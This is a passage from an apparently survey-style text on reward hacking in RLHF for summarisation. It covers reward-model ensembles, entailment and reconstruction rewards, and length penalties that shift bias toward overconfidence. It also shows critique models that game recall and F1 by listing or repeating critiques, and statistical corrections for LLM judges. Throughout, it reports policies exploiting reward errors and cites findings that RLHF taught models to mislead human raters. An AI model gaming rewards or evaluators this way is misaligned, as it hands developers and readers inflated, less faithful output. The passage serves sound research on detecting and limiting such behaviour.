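|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| B (false) | 3.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
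| Overstated | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

Model 1 overrates B so badly that the mean puts B above A. The minimum and the variance penalty both put A first again. But all three models overrate the overstated summary, perhaps because the labellers missed the same omission, so every rule ranks it above A. The three scores are nearly the same, so the variance penalty is almost zero.

Taking the minimum can also penalize a good summary, since it gets a low score if just one model underrates it. The minimum makes sense only if the models use the same scale. Preference pairs don't fix the level of a model's scores, so a model that scored everything 10 points higher than the others would never have the lowest score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards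 zero.

Researchers trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models each chose correctly about 71% of the time. Yet when choosing the best of 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to which summaries a reward model will favour once a developer starts selecting for high scores.

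Ensembles of five reward models did better than single ones. With best-of-n sampling on Reddit posts, the chosen summaries beat the starting model's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five separate pretraining runs. These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference pairs, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. Ratings from a language model without that training also put the ensembles ahead, but showed more over-optimisation.

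Even with the ensembles, the policy exploited errors that the reward models shared. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, the Reddit summaries were twice as long and shared twice as much text with the post. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but every reward model strongly favored longer summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for close decisions but poorly for text far from the training data, where all the members can be wrong in the same way.

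Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles. Using the lowest score in the ensemble, or penalising variance between its scores, removed over-optimisation from best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, even when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, both methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered quality. But the study measured quality with a gold reward model, and its wrong labels were random. Consistent errors by human labellers, which every member of an ensemble can learn, may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

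An ensemble of five reward models has to score every summary five times. WARM (weight averaged reward models), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the parameters of several reward models to make a single model, which scores each summary once. The models have to start from the same pretrained model, because the parameters of separately pretrained models don't correspond to one another. WARM therefore can't use the more varied ensembles of separately pretrained models that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. An averaged model also gives only one score, so a developer can't take the minimum of several scores or penalise disagreement between them.

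### Rewarding faithfulness directly

Ensembles try to predict labellers' preferences more reliably. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded one quality instead, using an NLI model that estimates whether the source entails the summary:

reward = (1 − α) × log(probability of entailment) − α × log(policy's probability of the summary / starting model's probability)

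The second term is the usual KL penalty. The summarisers were trained on XSum, whose reference summaries are the opening sentences of BBC articles and often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't. A model that imitates these references learns to add unsupported details. For the human ratings, three people answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries per system.

| | Imitation only | Strong KL penalty | Weak KL penalty |
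|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the NLI model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Faithful, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Salient, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary words that are also in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |

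Human raters passed far fewer summaries than the NLI model did, but the gap was about as large before training (37 points for the imitation model) as after it (38 points for the version with the weak penalty), so most of the gain seems to be real. The fall in ROUGE is not a concern, because ROUGE measures overlap with the reference summaries, and people judged only 23.6% of those faithful. The strong and weak penalties are harder to compare, because the two versions also sampled words with different amounts of randomness.

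Using the same NLI model to remove unfaithful references before imitation training helped much less. The share of summaries that people judged faithful rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, which is within the margin of error.

Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict had changed during training with the strong penalty, to see how the policy became more faithful. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader. One summary originally said that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a three-year-old boy died at a water park. The later version omitted the suspected offence and passed the entailment check. It also gave the boy's age as four, so at least one version had his age wrong.

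A summariser can safely earn this reward by leaving information out or copying sentences from the source. For example, "A trial tested a drug in people over 70" follows from the drug-trial source but tells the reader almost nothing. An 11-billion-parameter summariser drifted only mildly. Its summaries became 18% shorter with the weak penalty, and the copied passages became only slightly longer. A 220-million-parameter summariser, trained with the strong-penalty settings, gamed the reward by writing summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, which makes the KL penalty on them bigger.

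Ensembles did little to prevent this drift. When Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of NLI models as the reward, every model gave higher scores to short summaries, and the policy soon left out numbers as well.

The reward also missed some additions. People judged 39 of the 100 summaries from the weak-penalty version unfaithful by majority vote. In 28 of those, the fault was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title that wasn't in the article. The NLI model had passed most of these 28. More training on the same reward can't remove errors that the NLI model doesn't detect.

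### Rewarding what a reader could recover

An entailment reward ignores what a summary leaves out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, reward a summariser for preserving information, without using reference summaries. Their model condenses the working history of AI agents, which search the web or write code over many steps, so that the agent doesn't have to reread everything. Training works as follows:

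1. The summariser reads a long history and writes a summary.
2. A program splits the history into passages of about 512 tokens and hides half of them.
3. A second language model, which doesn't change during training, tries to rewrite the hidden passages using the summary and whatever is still visible.
4. A judge compares each reconstruction with the original. Recall is the share of the original that the reconstruction recovers, and precision is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports.

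The reward is

average of (precision + recall) over the hidden passages − λ × (summary length / maximum length)

Suppose the program hides "It eased pain in some" from the drug-trial source. Summary A doesn't help the second model restore that sentence, but the summary "The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients, but it eased pain in some" does. If the program hides the sentence about deaths instead, Summary B would lead the second model to write that the drug reduced deaths, which would lower precision. One reward can therefore penalise both omissions and false claims.

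Zhang and colleagues set the length penalty λ to 0.1, so a summary that uses its whole length allowance loses 0.1 from a maximum score of 2. A weaker penalty produced needlessly long summaries, and stronger ones made the summariser leave out useful information.

They also trained the same 2-billion-parameter model with a judge's overall verdict on each summary as the reward. The table shows how well agents performed with each kind of summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

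| | Web search | Coding | Memory questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained summariser | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Trained on a judge's verdict | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Full history, no summary | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The reconstruction reward did best on these overall scores but not on every kind of memory question, although the paper describes it as consistently the best. On questions about facts that had changed, the model trained on a judge's verdict scored 0.71, against 0.43 for the one trained on reconstruction.

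News readers and agents need different things. A language model can easily expand "all-cause mortality", so this reward would not penalise D for its jargon, and it might even favour a dense shorthand that people couldn't read. The hidden passages are also random, so a minor detail can count as much as the main finding. A summariser could also leave out a fact that the second model can guess but a human reader might not.

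### Fresh labels on the policy's own output

Eisenstein and colleagues found that different reward models' scores for a policy's summaries diverged as reinforcement learning went on. A natural response is to keep collecting labels on the policy's latest output, as OpenAI's two early summarisation projects did.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared a scorer that they kept updating during training with one that they trained only once. Their policy wrote critiques of chatbot answers, not summaries, and the scorer predicted how well each critique would match one written by a person. The scorer updated on the policy's latest critiques stayed accurate throughout training, while the other started out about as accurate and then got steadily worse.

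Fresh labels help only if the labellers notice what has gone wrong. Ziegler's policy kept copying despite regular retraining of the reward model, because the labellers preferred copied text. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues warn more generally that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

### Removing the effect of length

Reward models often overrate long texts, so many developers subtract a length penalty from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else this penalty changes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model using a reward model's score minus λ for every 100 tokens, with four runs for each value of λ.

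| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same even with the penalty, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have called the correction a success.

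Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Once length no longer raises the reward, the policy exploits another feature that the reward model overrates, in this case confidence. Hedges add words, so they are easy to cut. With λ at 8, the penalty is 0.08 points per token, and removing "in some" from "eased pain in some" would reduce it by about 0.16 points. The hedge would survive only if it added at least that much to the reward model's score.

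The experiment is stronger evidence that the harm occurs than that this explanation is correct. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15. Shorter answers may leave the model less room to work out a fact before stating it, which would lower accuracy even if the wording became no more confident.

A correction can also fail to remove the length bias. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across a whole set of chat answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of the four, this new bias was larger than the old one. On school mathematics problems, the corrected models favoured longer answers,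 and one of them chose correct answers 3.6 percentage points less often than before.

They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can reliably separate a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same, and only the policy's starting model changes. With one starting model, quality improves and no other bias changes. With others, quality improves but another bias grows, or quality falls, whether or not another bias grows. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to compare texts from policies trained before and after the correction, and measure other features as well as quality. They surveyed 30 published studies of such corrections, and none reported enough to tell the cases apart.

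### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

Another approach changes the preference pairs so that the reward model never learns the unwanted feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to create two kinds of extra pairs. In some, the texts differ mainly in one quality that matters, such as accuracy, and the label favours the better text. Others are labelled as ties, and one way to make these is to attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. If we attached A and the longer promotional summary from the previous section to an article about football, both would be useless, so the reward model would learn not to raise a score just for length or words such as "landmark".

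The hard part is deciding what is irrelevant. Tone hardly matters when a chatbot answers a mathematics question, but a reward model for headlines has to distinguish A from C. A developer who labelled them a tie because they report the same result would train the model to ignore sensationalism.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward model so that its scores are statistically independent of length. It does this without writing new texts, because it is hard to turn a 100-word answer into a 50-word one that is otherwise the same. The paper acknowledges that independence is necessary but not sufficient for ignoring length. A model could overrate long summaries of some articles and underrate long summaries of others, and the two errors would cancel out in the overall figures, much like the hidden biases that Lamparth and colleagues found. Enforcing independence can also remove useful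 information, because a longer summary is sometimes better.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that should determine the reward from those that shouldn't. For answers to mathematics problems, the reward model's average reward was nearly the same at every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This result comes from a fixed set of answers, so by Lamparth and colleagues' argument, it can't establish what a policy trained on this reward would do.

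### Reward models that write critiques

Some newer reward models write a critique of two texts before choosing between them. This should make the choice easier to check, but with only two options a model can choose correctly for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. They therefore added a bonus for critiques that made the same points as a human critic.

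Two formulas for the bonus each led to a different kind of gaming. The first was recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to write many critiques, because extra ones could raise recall but never lower it. F1, which replaced recall, also counts precision, but after long training the model began to repeat identical critiques.

Both tricks could increase the model's reward. For example, suppose the human critic makes two points and the model gets a bonus if its F1 is above 0.5, as in the main version of the method.

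| What the model writes | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two critiques, one of which matches | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twenty critiques that cover both points once | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| One matching critique ten times, plus one that doesn't match | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Writing 20 critiques doubles recall but sharply lowers F1. Repeating the matching critique, however, raises F1 above the threshold if the scorer counts every copy. Wang and colleagues therefore instructed the scorer to check for repeated arguments.

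With these changes, the bonus made the reward model somewhat more accurate. The paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 64.8% over seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it. But the seven scores listed for the version with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is probably closer to 2 points than 3. In comparisons judged by four language models, a chat model trained on the improved reward model won 52% and lost 39% against one trained on the ordinary version. Its answers were also shorter.

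### Does every added term open a new way to game?

The critique experiments seem to support the claim that each new reward term creates a new loophole. The length penalty, which lowered accuracy, and the entailment reward, which a small summariser satisfied by writing less, also seem to support it.

The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. Roit and colleagues rewarded their largest summariser only for entailment and for staying close to the starting model, yet people also found its summaries more salient and concise. Paulus and colleagues got better human ratings from combining a ROUGE reward with ordinary training than from using either alone. Replacing recall with F1 removed the incentive to write endless critiques, and the repetition appeared only after much longer training.

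The risk of gaming also depends on what the developer adds to the reward. A term that measures a new feature, such as length or the number of matching points, gives the policy something new to exaggerate. A KL penalty or a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble mostly limits how far the policy can exploit the existing reward. Collecting fresh labels, improving the preference pairs, and giving a headline writer tested explanations of why headlines win add no term to the reward.

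Adding a term to the reward can also correct a problem that another term created. A length penalty encourages the policy to drop "in some", and a reconstruction reward can offset that incentive. But the policy can still sacrifice any quality that none of the terms measures. A reward made up of entailment, reconstruction and length has no term for tone, so adding "shamefully" to a faithful summary might reduce the reward by little more than the length penalty for one word.

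## Evaluation procedures that combine automatic scores with human checks

Developers need evidence other than the reward score to notice which qualities a policy has lost in raising that score. People can review only a small share of a model's summaries, while an LLM judge can score all of them but makes systematic errors. Combining human ratings with the judge's scores can give a better estimate of summary quality than using either alone.

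### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Suppose an LLM judge checks 1,000 summaries for faithfulness and passes 92% of them. People and the judge then both check another random 100 summaries from the same program:

| | People pass it | People fail it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 79 | 11 | 90 |
| Judge fails it | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

On these 100 summaries, the judge's pass rate is 9 points too high. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies that difference to the larger set:

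corrected rate = judge's rate on the 1,000 + (human rate − judge's rate on the 100) = 92% + (81% − 90%) = 83%

The uncertainty comes from both samples:

standard error = √(variance of the judge's verdicts / 1,000 + variance of (human − judge) / 100)

With 11 disagreements in one direction and 2 in the other, the second variance is 0.13 − 0.09², or 0.122. The standard error is then √(0.074/1,000 + 0.122/100), or about 3.6 percentage points. The 100 human labels alone give an estimate of 81% with a standard error of 3.9 points. The judge's uncorrected 92% has a standard error of 0.9 points, so it looks much more precise, but it is probably much further from the truth.

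The gain is small because the judge doesn't predict individual human verdicts well. Those verdicts have a variance of 0.154, and subtracting the judge's verdicts lowers it only to 0.122. More judge verdicts would hardly help, since even a million would leave the standard error at 3.5 points. A judge with the same pass rate but fewer errors would help more. If it disagreed with people on only 9 summaries, and wrongly passed all 9, the standard error would fall to 3.0 points.

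A later version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it predicts people poorly:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 1,000 − judge's rate on the 100)

Here the best λ is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 82% with a standard error of 3.4 points. People would have to read about 132 summaries to get the same precision without the judge.

### A limit on the savings

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had already applied the same idea, under the name control variates, to metrics such as ROUGE in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They collected human ratings of the language quality of CNN/DailyMail summaries and the correctness of answers to questions. Adding the automatic metrics reduced the number of human judgements needed by only 7% to 13%.

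They also proved that the method gets as much as possible from a given metric and set of raters. No other unbiased method has a smaller error in the worst case. If the metric can score an unlimited number of texts, the saving is

labels needed without the metric / labels needed with it = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average opinion of many raters, and γ measures how much raters disagree about the same summary, relative to how much the summaries really differ. Saving many labels requires both a high ρ and a low γ. For ratings of overall quality, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric could only halve the number of labels. If γ were 0 but ρ were 0.5, the saving would be only 25%.

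When Chaganty and colleagues had workers correct each summary and measured the amount of editing, γ fell to 0.36, which raises the maximum saving from a factor of 2 to 3.8. However, an edited summary cost about $0.40 and a rating about $0.15, so with the weak metrics of 2018, buying more ratings was probably still better value. Editing also measures something slightly different from quality, since a serious error such as a missing "not" takes one word to fix.

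The proof doesn't limit how good a judge can become. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025), a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model saved more human labels than GPT-4 did on both benchmarks. A developer who already has human labels could therefore use some to improve the judge and a separate set to correct its scores.

### Guidance on reporting judge results

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction based on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good summaries that the judge passes, which is 79/81 in the example. Specificity is the share of bad ones that it fails, which is only 8/19. The correction is

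corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 86%, with a standard error of 5.9 points, so the 100 human labels alone would give a more precise estimate. The corrected estimate is unstable because it depends heavily on a specificity measured on 19 summaries. If about 83% of a program's summaries are faithful, this correction beats human labels alone only when the judge correctly classifies at least about 90% of faithful summaries and 90% of unfaithful ones. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on chatbot comparisons was that accurate, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

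Unlike PPI, the method allows the human sample to have a different mix of faithful and unfaithful summaries from the main set. Suppose 83% of the main set is faithful, but a developer reuses an old collection of human labels in which half the summaries are faithful. With the error rates above, the judge would pass 91% of the main set and 78% of the old collection. PPI would subtract 28 points and report 63%, which is 20 points too low. The correction by Lee and colleagues would still give 83%, as long as the judge's two error rates were the same in both sets.

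That condition can fail when a developer compares two summarisers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when the error rates come from one model's output and the developer applies them to another's. Suppose a new summariser makes subtler errors than the old one, and the judge passes 95% of faithful summaries from both:

| | Old summariser | New summariser |
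|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries | 80% | 75% |
| Share of unfaithful summaries the judge catches | 80% | 40% |
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 86% |
| Rate after correction with the old error rates | 80% | 88% |

Suppose a new summariser is 5 points worse than the old one, but the judge scores it 6 points higher and the correction widens this false lead to 8 points. Fiedler found a real case with biology questions, where using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. The judges were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's. The safe course is to collect human labels for each summariser.

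Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) show that high agreement with people is a weak defence of uncorrected judge scores, though researchers often rely on it. For scores on a rating scale, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A judge can agree closely with people and still give longer summaries slightly higher marks. If one program writes longer summaries, a large enough test will then find a statistically significant difference that people wouldn't see.

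Arawjo therefore recommends a correction even when agreement looks good, with at least 30 human labels per system. Developers should pick the texts for labelling at random and not use them to tune the judge's prompt, because that would make the judge look more accurate than it is. A report should state the judge's exact version and prompt, how the researchers sampled the texts, and the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. Arawjo suggests aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the worked example has a squared correlation of 0.27, so it is of limited use.

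These formulas also assume that earlier results don't affect which texts people label. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most studies that apply PPI to AI evaluation make this kind of assumption. A team that sends raters more examples whenever two programs look close needs a method designed for labels collected this way.

### Independent checks during training

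A corrected score applies to one version of a summariser, and training keeps producing new versions. To track the changes, a developer can save the summariser at several checkpoints and have each version summarise the same unseen articles. People then compare a random sample of these summaries with the starting model's, without knowing which version wrote each one. A held-out automatic judge, whose scores are never used in the reward, can compare all of them.

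If the training reward keeps rising, the two checks can help explain why:

| Held-out judge | Human comparisons | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | The summaries are better, or both checks share a blind spot |
| Falls | Fall | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward |
| Rises | Fall | The held-out judge shares the reward's errors, but people notice them |
| Falls | Rise | People are missing errors, or the judge dislikes something harmless |

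If training makes summaries longer without adding information, two automatic judges that both overrate length could keep giving higher scores while readers lose patience. If training removes hedges, an automatic judge that checks each claim could give lower scores while people prefer the more confident wording. In that case, someone has to compare the disputed summaries with their sources.

Separate judges and reward models often make the same mistakes, so it helps to give the held-out judge a different task from the one used to produce the reward. For example, if the reward is based on overall preference, the held-out judge could check individual claims.

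A held-out judge also becomes less independent whenever developers act on its scores. If a team uses the judge to pick the best of 20 checkpoints, it may pick one whose flaws the judge does not detect. The final comparison therefore needs new articles, scored either by people or by a judge that was not used to choose the checkpoint.

Human comparisons need fairly large samples. With 200 comparisons per checkpoint, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a fall from 65% to 50%, but not one from 65% to 60%. PPI can make the estimates somewhat more precise, but each checkpoint needs its own human labels because the judge's error rates may change as the policy changes.

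Automatic scores and human checks can fail together if labellers keep overlooking the same error, such as writing "The drug eased pain in older patients" when it did so only in some of them. A reward model and a held-out judge trained on those labels may both give such summaries high scores, and the labellers will miss the error again when they compare checkpoints. The reward, the judge's score and the human preference rate can then all rise while the summaries become less faithful.

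Research on other tasks suggests this risk is realistic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human feedback made answers more convincing to people with limited time, but not more often correct. PPI does not protect against this because it treats the human labels as correct. If those labels are too lenient, like some examined in *Averaging Bias* (Zhang et al.), using them to correct a strict judge would make its results less accurate.

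### Test sets made of small edits

A tester can look for a shared blind spot by planting errors in known places. The tester takes a carefully checked summary, makes one small change, and sees whether the scorer responds correctly. The original summary here is "The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients, but it eased pain in some." The last column gives ROUGE-1 against the editor's nine-word reference, without stemming.

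| Edit | Edited summary | What should happen | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients, but it eased pain in some. | | 0.75 |
| Dropped "not" | The drug did reduce deaths in older patients, and it eased pain in some. | Faithfulness falls sharply | 0.70 |
| Swapped roles | The drug did not ease pain in older patients, but it reduced deaths in some. | Faithfulness falls sharply | 0.67 |
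| Lost hedge | The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients, but it eased pain. | Faithfulness falls | 0.82 |
| Heated verb | The drug flopped at reducing deaths in older patients, but it eased pain in some. | Tone falls, faithfulness stays about the same | 0.50 |
| Harmless rewording | Deaths among older patients did not fall with the drug, but it eased pain in some. | Nothing changes | 0.64 |

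ROUGE-1 penalises the harmless rewording more than either edit that reverses the findings, and it gives a higher score when the hedge is dropped because the summary is shorter. With stemming, "reduced" would match "reduce", and the swapped version would score 0.75, the same as the original.

The test needs the harmless rewording because a scorer that lowered its mark after any change would otherwise appear to catch every error. The edits also need to read naturally, because a judge could mark down an odd-sounding sentence without comparing it with the source. The version without "not" therefore has "and" instead of "but".

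Evaluators should report the results for each kind of edit separately. A judge that caught 98% of dropped negations, 96% of swapped roles and 40% of lost hedges would average 78%, which hides the weakness that matters most for medical news. A hundred examples of each kind are enough for a rough check. If a judge catches all 100, its true failure rate for that kind of edit is probably below 3%.

Edit tests can't estimate how often a summariser makes each mistake, since the tester decides how many of each to include. Another reason for caution is that Goyal and Durrett found that artificial errors differ from the errors models make on XSum. A tester can reduce the difference by editing verified summaries from the latest policy and copying mistakes that people have found in its output. Exposure audits before training can also help the tester choose which patterns to include. If the developers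 then train on these examples, they will need new ones to test the result.

The same edits can test human raters. Suppose a developer removes a hedge from each of 50 summaries and mixes them, unmarked, into the set that raters check, and the raters pass 30 of them. Agreement with those raters is then a poor measure of whether a judge can detect missing hedges. The developer needs better labels for that error before using them to correct a judge or train a reward model.

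### Helping raters find errors

People may find it easier to confirm a mistake than to notice it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries by imitating critiques from people. The summaries answered questions about a passage, and human raters looked for flaws with or without the model's critiques.

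Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques helped with both human-written and model-written summaries, including some that people had written to mislead. For the overstated drug-trial summary, a useful critique would be "The source reports pain relief only in some patients." A rater can confirm this in a few seconds by rereading the second sentence of the source.

Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee a better overall judgement, because a rater might give too much weight to minor complaints. A lack of critiques is also weak evidence that a summary is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognise flawed answers with how well they explain the flaws, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out.

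OpenAI later tested the approach on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024). Evaluators preferred a trained model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The model also caught more bugs than paid reviewers, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Critiques of summaries may be harder to check, because raters can disagree about whether a missing detail matters, while a programmer can run the code to check a reported bug.

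Critiques can also make the human check less independent. If the critic and the reward model both miss that a summary has dropped a qualification, the critic may draw raters' attention to other parts of the summary. As a simple precaution, raters can record a verdict before they see any critiques and revise it afterward. The first verdict shows what they noticed without help, and comparing it with the revised one shows how much the critiques changed their minds. Edits made to some summaries without the raters' knowledge can test whether the revised verdicts are more accurate.

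### Testing what readers learn

Raters give opinions about a summary, but a reader test measures what people know after reading it. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, developed a measure of this kind for science news. Readers answer six questions from memory, read the text, and then answer the same questions without looking back at it. Each question has an "I do not know" option, which counts as incorrect. The score is

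knowledge gain = share correct after reading − share correct before reading

A second version, the normalised gain, adjusts for what readers already knew by dividing the gain by the share of questions they got wrong at first. If readers go from 40% to 85% correct, the gain is 45 points and the normalised gain is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75.

On the drug trial, this test could detect both falsehood and jargon. Readers of B would confidently choose the wrong answer when asked whether the drug reduced deaths, and their scores could fall. Many general readers of D would still answer "I do not know", while doctors would answer correctly, so each audience would have its own score. C would be harder to catch because someone could read "Shocking failure: drug leaves older patients to die" and still give the right answer. Testing for tone would therefore also require asking readers how dangerous the drug seemed.

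In the first study, 30 science and engineering undergraduates read professional news articles, paper abstracts and social media posts about 30 research topics. Each student read all three formats, but on different topics. Average scores after reading were 80% for the news articles, 75% for the abstracts and 49% for the posts. Knowledge gain did not differ significantly between news articles and abstracts, but the news articles took an average of 168 seconds to read and the abstracts only 92. The abstracts may therefore have been more efficient for readers with little time, although the students' technical background probably helped them with the abstracts.

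Because human tests are expensive, Soós and colleagues also built a simulated reader from a language model. A model that answered the questions directly was far more accurate than the students and never chose "I do not know". To make it behave more like a student, they gave it one of five reader profiles and had it write a short memory of the article. It then used only that memory to assign a probability to each option, including "I do not know".

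These changes brought the overall proportions of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers close to the students', especially for news and abstracts. But the correlation between simulated and human knowledge gain was only 0.26, so the simulator could not reliably predict which articles taught readers more.

The researchers then used simulated gains to choose training articles for a news-writing model and compared the result with their strongest automatic baseline. Human readers answered questions before and after reading articles on 20 topics.

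| | Baseline | Selected for simulated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% |
| Correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Knowledge gain | 44.6 points | 45.7 points |
| Normalised gain, people | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Normalised gain, simulated readers | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The simulator correctly predicted which system would do better and by roughly how much, but its gains were less than half as large as people's. Its predictions for single topics were again only weakly related to the human results. The improvement itself is uncertain, because the difference in normalised gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and the difference of about one point in plain knowledge gain was not (p = 0.695).

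In a separate comparison, people preferred the new system's articles 87% of the time, even though the difference in learning was small. This suggests that reader tests and preference labels measure different things. ROUGE and BLEU scores had almost no correlation with people's normalised gains, and an LLM judge's ratings of accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity correlated with them only weakly.

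People who answer the test questions beforehand know what to look for, so they may learn more from the article than an ordinary reader would. A second group that answered only after reading would show how large this effect is. The result also depends on which facts the questions cover. If all six were about the number of patients, their ages and the death rate, a summary could drop "in some" from the pain result without losing any marks.

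Using knowledge gain as a training reward would bring back gaming. Soós and colleagues used it only to filter training data, and warn that training on it directly could fit the model to the questions or the simulator's quirks. A policy could learn to fill its summaries with likely answers, much as rubric training taught models to satisfy checklist items. For a final human test, someone who has not seen the summaries could write new questions from the source, including at least one about each important limit on the findings.
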